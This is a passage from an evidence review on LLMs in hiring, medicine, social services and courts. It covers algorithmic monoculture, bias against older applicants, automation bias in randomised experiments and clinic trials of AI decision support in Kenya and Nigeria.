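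The clearest shared bias was against older applicants. Post-training lowered their chance of an interview relative to younger applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and this relative chance fell in eight of the ten models. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants who appeared to be between 45 and 58, and 14.5% for those who appeared to be 35 or younger. The average shifts for race and sex slightly favoured Black and female applicants, but one or two models accounted for much of each shift.

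Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made exclusion more unequal, which is true in absolute terms but not in relative terms. The gap between the most and least excluded of the eight groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. However, the highest rate was nearly three times the lowest before post-training (8.3% against 2.9%) and less than twice the lowest afterwards (21.7% against 12.2%).

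The overall exclusion rate also depended heavily on the form of the question. When the models rated one applicant from 1 to 10, exclusion rose from below 1% in the base versions to between 47% and 55% after post-training, depending on the group. The bias against older applicants also appeared with this question, so it is a firmer result than any particular exclusion rate.

### Rejections in real applications

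The best evidence from actual hiring concerns simple classifiers, an older kind of algorithm than LLMs. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play short online games and predicts from their play whether they resemble an employer's current staff. Pymetrics usually trains a separate model for each client.

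The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If their decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The expected figures are rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's rejection rate and still found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

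One likely reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in every application during that time. Exclusion also depended on where people applied. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge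 that they had no measure of how good the applicants were.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

A job that one applicant doesn't get usually goes to someone else. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), firms have a fixed number of jobs and fill all of them, so sharing an algorithm changes who ends up without work but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan give an example with three candidates and two jobs. If nothing is known about how the firms rank people, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left without a job, whether the firms share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs). With separate rankings, someone can miss out even though both firms rank them second.

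Peng and Garg argue that a shared algorithm benefits applicants on average. Applicants it scores highly get offers from every firm and can take the one they like best. When firms evaluate applicants separately, many people get only one offer, from a firm they like less. A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can afford to send many applications, because each extra application no longer brings an independent evaluation.

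A single shared evaluation can still leave a strong applicant without a job. Under the model's main assumptions about errors, nearly all the strongest applicants find a job somewhere when many firms evaluate people separately.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by simulating a market with 60 applicants and 30 single-job firms. As predicted, applicants who found jobs got closest to their first choice when every firm used the same LLM. In that market, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times when firms chose at random. In a smaller market with human ratings of the applicants, firms using LLMs did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the latest models. The latest models agreed with one another more than a random mix did, but their accuracy mattered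 more than the lost diversity.

The argument from fixed places does not apply to every high-stakes decision. For example, one patient can get a correct diagnosis without depriving another of one. A second chatbot can catch a dangerous condition that the first one missed, unless both miss it in the same patients. Peng and Garg also do not address bias, so their result does not show that a shared algorithm would treat older applicants fairly.

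Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If every recruiter relies on one platform and the platform stops showing a good candidate after a poor start, nobody will discover that the candidate is good. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely between them to identify the better of two options than a single group that shared all its information.

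*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which LLMs make the shippers' choices. The LLMs agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they continued to agree depended on how the market worked, since prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices.

### Training several models on the same data

Some shared errors come from shared training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that do not all fail on the same person. The answer depends on why a single model fails.

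If a model fails on a person because of random choices made during training, retraining with different random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for replicable methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples when the random choices stay the same. Under their conditions, the chance that every model fails on a given person shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

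Retraining does not help a person if the training data contain nobody like them. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career path that the models must learn to recognise. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody with that path, and every model trained on that sample may then reject such applicants. Reducing the chance to 1% requires a sample of about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems no training method can avoid this need for more data.

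Separate datasets work better. If a model trained on one random sample has a 20% chance of failing on a particular person, three models trained on independent samples have a 0.8% chance of all failing (0.2^3). Commercial LLMs are unlikely to come close to this, because their developers train them on much of the same web text. The theorems cover classifiers that sort cases into two groups, so they do not predict how often LLMs fail together.

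### Market concentration and the limits of the simulations

The available figures on concentration are mostly about hiring software, not LLMs. Bommasani and colleagues cite reports that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Bone and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of UK companies used AI in hiring. None of them shows how many employers let an LLM reject applicants, or how many rely on the same LLM.

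The number of vendors does not show how often employers' models will reject the same people, because different vendors may build on the same foundation model and a single vendor may sell models that disagree. Even among customers of one vendor, pymetrics, employers rarely shared a model. Only 42 of its models served more than one employer, and very few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

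The simulations probably overstate how alike employers' decisions would be if they all used LLMs. Kim and colleagues gave every firm in a market the same job description and the same set of applicants. Real employers write their own prompts, look for different things and often add interviews or tests. Bone and colleagues used short structured profiles instead of full résumés, and one workflow for all the models. However, Kim and colleagues' exclusion simulation spread firms across 20 LLMs. If most employers in a real market used one of the same two or three, applicants would have fewer separate chances.

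Measuring exclusion directly requires records that follow an applicant across employers. US employers report workforce figures to the government only in aggregate, so regulators cannot link one person's rejections from different employers. Bommasani and colleagues propose that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such records from hiring vendors, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

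## Randomised experiments with people who use a model's advice

The usual safeguard against a model's errors is to keep a "human in the loop" who checks the output before anyone acts on it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that this only works if people review the output well and consistently, which they do not always do. Researchers can test the safeguard by randomly choosing which people see a model's advice on a task. In several such experiments, professionals did better with a mostly accurate model than without one, but accepted many of its mistakes. Members of the public did no better with a model, and did worse on one task.

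### Members of the public and ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the list of relevant conditions.

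The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
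| Mentioned during the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The control group named one significantly more often than the users of any model. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, which implies that it named one in roughly 45% of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and about 43% of answers were right.

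When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, they supplied the whole scenario, but users decided for themselves what to type. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

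The second loss occurred between the model and the user. Even when a relevant condition was mentioned in the conversation, at most about half of the final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well picking suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

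The models' own errors limited how much they could help participants choose a course of action. Alone, the models chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, so a user who always followed the model would have done only about 13 percentage points better than the actual participants.

Two kinds of test without real users failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then had an LLM simulate the user in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores on each scenario were unrelated to people's scores for naming conditions and only weakly related to people's scores for choosing a course of action.

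The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms or give one clear recommendation. Either change could reduce the losses, but the model's exam score would not measure by how much. The participants were also healthy people who were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. People who are actually ill can check for symptoms the model asks about and have more reason to take care, but they may also be frightened or confused.

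### Physicians with mostly accurate advice

An earlier trial had similarly found that a model scored higher alone than doctors did when using it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes using their usual resources, with or without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it.

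One possible explanation was that physicians did not know how to prompt the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that guided the exchange and, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested it with 70 clinicians on the same vignettes. The clinician and the model each analysed the case. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first.

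Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the model for a second opinion and 85% when they used it for a first opinion. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. The 75% came from the second-opinion group's own answers before they saw the model's analysis, so part of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case twice. This problem does not affect the comparison between the 75% and the first-opinion group's score.

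The advice also did some harm. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, rose in 52 and stayed the same in 83.

The model's second opinion often repeated the clinician's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues compared the two sets of diagnoses in 58 cases. When the clinician answered first, the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the model went first, the figure was 3%. A doctor who starts with a wrong diagnosis may therefore see it repeated in the model's analysis. A hospital could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

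Training may also help physicians get more from a model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) examined this question in a trial of 60 physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians have AI training or use a collaborative system.

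### How the model explains its answer

The format of an explanation can affect whether doctors follow a model's advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's advice, mistakes included, in one of three formats.

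| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

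Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, but the last column shows little sign that it helped radiologists reject wrong advice. Those who saw it followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The clearest difference is that people who saw a list were much more likely to accept a wrong first entry. These percentages come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the wrong cases differed between formats. In some of those cases, radiologists might have made the same mistake without the advice.

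The step-by-step advice was also right more often, which explains part of its advantage. On cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. The step-by-step group still did best in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

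In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered once before seeing the model's response, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. When the response was biased, their answers frequently stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect was. Physicians have to know a disease fairly well to spot a flawed step in an argument about it, and few know rare blood diseases well.

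### Physicians and planted errors

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by deciding in advance which advice will be wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and planted errors in the other group's suggestions for three of the six vignettes.

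Physicians who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those who received suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors lowered accuracy only on the vignettes that contained them, accuracy on those vignettes fell by about 23 percentage points.

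Because the trial had no group without AI, it shows that these physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

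Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce overreliance on a model's advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the suggestions. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

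The physicians saw the average of ratings from three LLMs, each from a different model family. This method is well suited to errors planted by researchers, because other models are not especially likely to make the same ones. But Kim and colleagues found that models share many of their natural mistakes, and a shared mistake could get a green light. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

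The researchers chose the error rates in all these experiments. In the 2025 trial, half of the suggestions given to the treatment group were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 12 of the last 40 were wrong. If a model were wrong in 5% of cases and accuracy on those cases still fell by 23 points, average accuracy would fall by only about one point. However, the drop on those cases might be larger, because people who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. Also, no patient could be harmed in these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The trials are good evidence that wrong advice lowers accuracy, but a hospital can't use their figures to predict how much its own accuracy would fall.

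### Benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), the most informative experiment outside medicine, varied the chatbot's error rate. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. A caseworker's wrong answer can cost a poor household money for food. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose correct or incorrect suggestions in advance to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

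The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers whose chatbots were 53% to 73% accurate got 57% right, compared with 73% for those whose chatbots were 80% to 93% accurate and 76% for those whose chatbots were 96% to 100% accurate. Caseworkers' scores improved little once chatbot accuracy passed about 80%. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

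Gosciak and colleagues also compared people's answers to the same questions when they were given a correct suggestion, an incorrect one or none. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the chatbot accuracy at which the gains from correct suggestions would equal the harm from incorrect ones.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
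|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot would help caseworkers with hard questions, which they usually got wrong when working alone, but one that was wrong a quarter of the time would make them less accurate on easy questions. The 81% figure is rough because this analysis included only four easy questions. Still, the result suggests that an organisation should test a chatbot separately on routine questions, because its mistakes there replace the most correct answers.

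Caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions regardless of quality. They spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one, so they took no extra time to check the suggestions.

The conditions were unusually favourable to the chatbot. Caseworkers didn't have to write prompts, and experts had helped select well-written suggestions. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker at work could check the policy manual.

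### What a human check adds

These experiments support using models to advise people more than they support relying on people to catch models' mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of the easy benefits questions correctly. Based on the figures above, its advice would raise caseworkers' accuracy on those questions from 75% to about 83%, but letting them overrule it would leave accuracy about 12 points lower than using its answers directly.

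An essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI consistently outperforms humans, it also outperforms humans working with AI, and that physicians who oversee AI may make some care worse. The trials by Goh and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues fit that view, since the model alone outscored the physicians who used it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between the model alone and the physicians who used it was small enough to be due to chance.

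But in all these comparisons, the model alone worked from a case that a person had already written up. The vignette scores therefore do not measure what a doctor adds by examining the patient and correcting the record. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so a reviewer could lower the score and still prevent the few fatal errors. None of the trials was large enough to measure whether reviewers do this.

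A human reviewer may also fail to correct a model's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI advice. When they saw recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

### Judges with real cases

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 serving trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, along with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without access to JudgeGPT.

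Districts with more judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved more cases. A district with the median share of such judges resolved an estimated 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. There were slightly fewer appeals, and the rated quality of written opinions rose slightly. Judges with the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course.

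The training also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for editing and summaries and less for open legal questions, where answers take longer to verify and are more likely to contain invented material. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, judges asked the tool to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own in only about a fifth of requests. Judges who decide a case before asking for help with the wording can compare the draft with their own reasoning, whereas the caseworkers in Los Angeles often had no firm answer to compare with the chatbot's.

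The experiment does not show whether the rulings were right. Few appeals could mean that the decisions were sound, or that the losing side could not afford to continue. The other quality measures concerned the writing, including its length, readability and an LLM's assessment of it. In a stronger test, experienced judges would review a sample of the case files and rulings without knowing who had used the tool.

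## Trials in working clinics

A trial in a working clinic, unlike an experiment with written cases, can follow what happens to the patients. Two such studies evaluated the LLM tool AI Consult at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In both, physicians who read the clinicians' notes rated decisions as better when clinicians had the tool, but neither study showed that patients recovered better. In a third study, in Nigeria, physicians judged LLM-assisted care plans after examining the same patients themselves, and saw little improvement.

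### How AI Consult works

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no senior colleague to ask. Each time the officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt also contains Kenyan treatment guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and sample responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

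A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinical officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, suspected a cold. A yellow alert flagged the baby's fast heart rate. Njeri listened to the heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed.

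The wording of the prompt determines how readily each alert colour appears. Penda had missing vital signs trigger a red alert. It relaxed the rule for incomplete patient histories because testing produced more pop-ups than officers could reasonably act on.

In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when that version was in use. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. Officers had left their notes unchanged in 62%. The newer version gives advice without a click, but officers can still ignore it.

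### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the newer version over nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing who had used the tool.

In the main study period, the raters found 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) with the tool, in relative terms. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

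OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the raters. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with agreement of 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one, so it does not explain the result. A more serious problem is that the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, and the raters saw only the notes. The largest improvement, 31.8%, was in history-taking, where an officer who asked the right question but did not record the answer looks the same in the notes as one who never asked.

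The result also includes the effect of a management campaign. In the first month, when officers had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each officer with the tool how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among these officers but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. The comparison group had no such campaign, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tool's advice from that of the campaign.

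Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Of those treated by officers with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients gave an answer.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes at the same company. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers randomised clinicians, and each patient belonged to the group of the clinician who saw them. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, of whom 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not.

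The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing which group the patient was in. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool, after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers.

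| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |

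None of these differences is statistically significant. In the first row, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but the odds ratio favours the tool. This can happen because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, and the adjusted odds ratio largely compares officers within the same clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while another supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. NPR reported the adjusted estimate, a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the unadjusted counts were 102 failures with the tool and 94 without.

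Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval makes a halving unlikely. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit, because under its own assumptions about clustering it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

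If the tool reduced treatment failures by 12.7%, the same proportion by which treatment errors fell in the earlier study, a trial would need about 134,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

The panel also read the notes of 2,000 visits and rated those written with the tool higher. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan, and both results were clearly significant. This supports the earlier finding, this time with raters whom OpenAI did not choose. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

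Officers often did not follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Automation bias, which is common in simulated cases, was therefore probably not the main problem.

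Two features of the trial may have made the tool look less useful. The researchers added no incentives to use it, whereas Penda had done so in the earlier study. The trial also began four days after that study ended. Penda has just over 100 clinical officers, so some in the control group had probably used AI Consult already. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

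### Physicians who saw the same patients

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested LLM feedback at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 660 patients and 21 community health workers. Each patient went through the following steps:

1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
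3. A physician examined the patient from scratch, wrote a separate plan and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which.

After receiving feedback from the LLM, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the first plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the revised plans included more tests that the physicians considered useless. This analysis covers only 450 patients because a software fault had fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks.

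The physicians were not fully blinded. Those who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, and they tended to prefer the plan they thought was assisted. Allowing for their guesses barely changed the results.

Three academic physicians then judged the plans for 59 of the patients from the written record alone, with two of them reviewing each patient.

| Judgment of the same 59 patients' plans | Academic physicians, from the record | Physicians who saw the patients |
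|---|---|---|
| First plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change in that share after LLM feedback | −15.8 points | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Change in the share with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points (not significant) |
| How much more often the revised plan was the less harmful one | +25.4 points | −7.1 points (not significant) |

The academics saw a clear improvement, but the on-site physicians did not. However, the sample is small, and the two groups' estimates of long-term harm are close. The patients were also not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues picked cases where the on-site physicians had rated the first plan very poorly or rated the two plans very differently.

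Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for much of the disagreement. The prompt told the LLM to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. But in the published sample response, the LLM put a patient's blood pressure first, although the patient had come about a painful joint. The academics gave such advice more credit than the on-site physicians did. The study cannot show which group was right. The academics had more training, so they may have judged the long-term risk better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that those patients would take the medicine for years.

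For a more objective check, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. They could then count how many of the known cases each plan would have detected.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| First plan: tests ordered | 364 | 31 | 48 |
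| First plan: cases detected | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Revised plan: tests ordered | 334 | 46 | 75 |
| Revised plan: cases detected | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Physician's plan: tests ordered | 147 | 15 | 22 |
| Physician's plan: cases detected | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The LLM feedback led to 27 extra anaemia tests but only one more detected case. Wider testing of symptomatic and other eligible adults found anaemia in 11% of them, so the extra tests did not go to the patients most likely to have it. The revised plans detected one fewer case of malaria than the first plans because the LLM advised waiting for a positive test before treatment, and a health worker mistakenly deleted the test but kept the drug. The 15 extra tests for urinary tract infection also detected one more case, and at 50 cents each they might still be worth their cost if finding a case is valuable enough.

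Health workers were poor at separating useful suggestions from unhelpful ones. Of the changes the LLM suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. GPT-5 sorted the suggestions, so these percentages depend on its judgment. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. Incomplete notes therefore explain only some of the unhelpful suggestions.

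### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

At Penda, the raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors therefore did not lead to a failure that the trial could count. Many primary care patients have illnesses that pass without treatment. A patient with a cold who is given an unnecessary antibiotic, for example, will usually recover anyway. For this reason, even a meaningful improvement in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly, according to Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

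Officers in the Kenyan trial could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, which could raise a plan's rating without changing what the patient received or did at home. There is some evidence that care did change, since adjusted spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool. That difference is larger than the LLM's cost of $0.04 per patient, but may not exceed the full cost of running the system. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

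Each way of judging the tool leaves something out:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Ratings of notes | Anything the clinician did but did not write down, or wrote down but did not do |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Benefits that take years, such as fewer strokes from better control of blood pressure |
| Hospital admission or death | Less serious harm, and any modest effect, since only 31 of the 9,347 patients analysed in Kenya had either |
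| Ratings by a physician who saw the patient | Mistakes that the physician also makes |
| Laboratory tests | Every condition that the tests do not cover |

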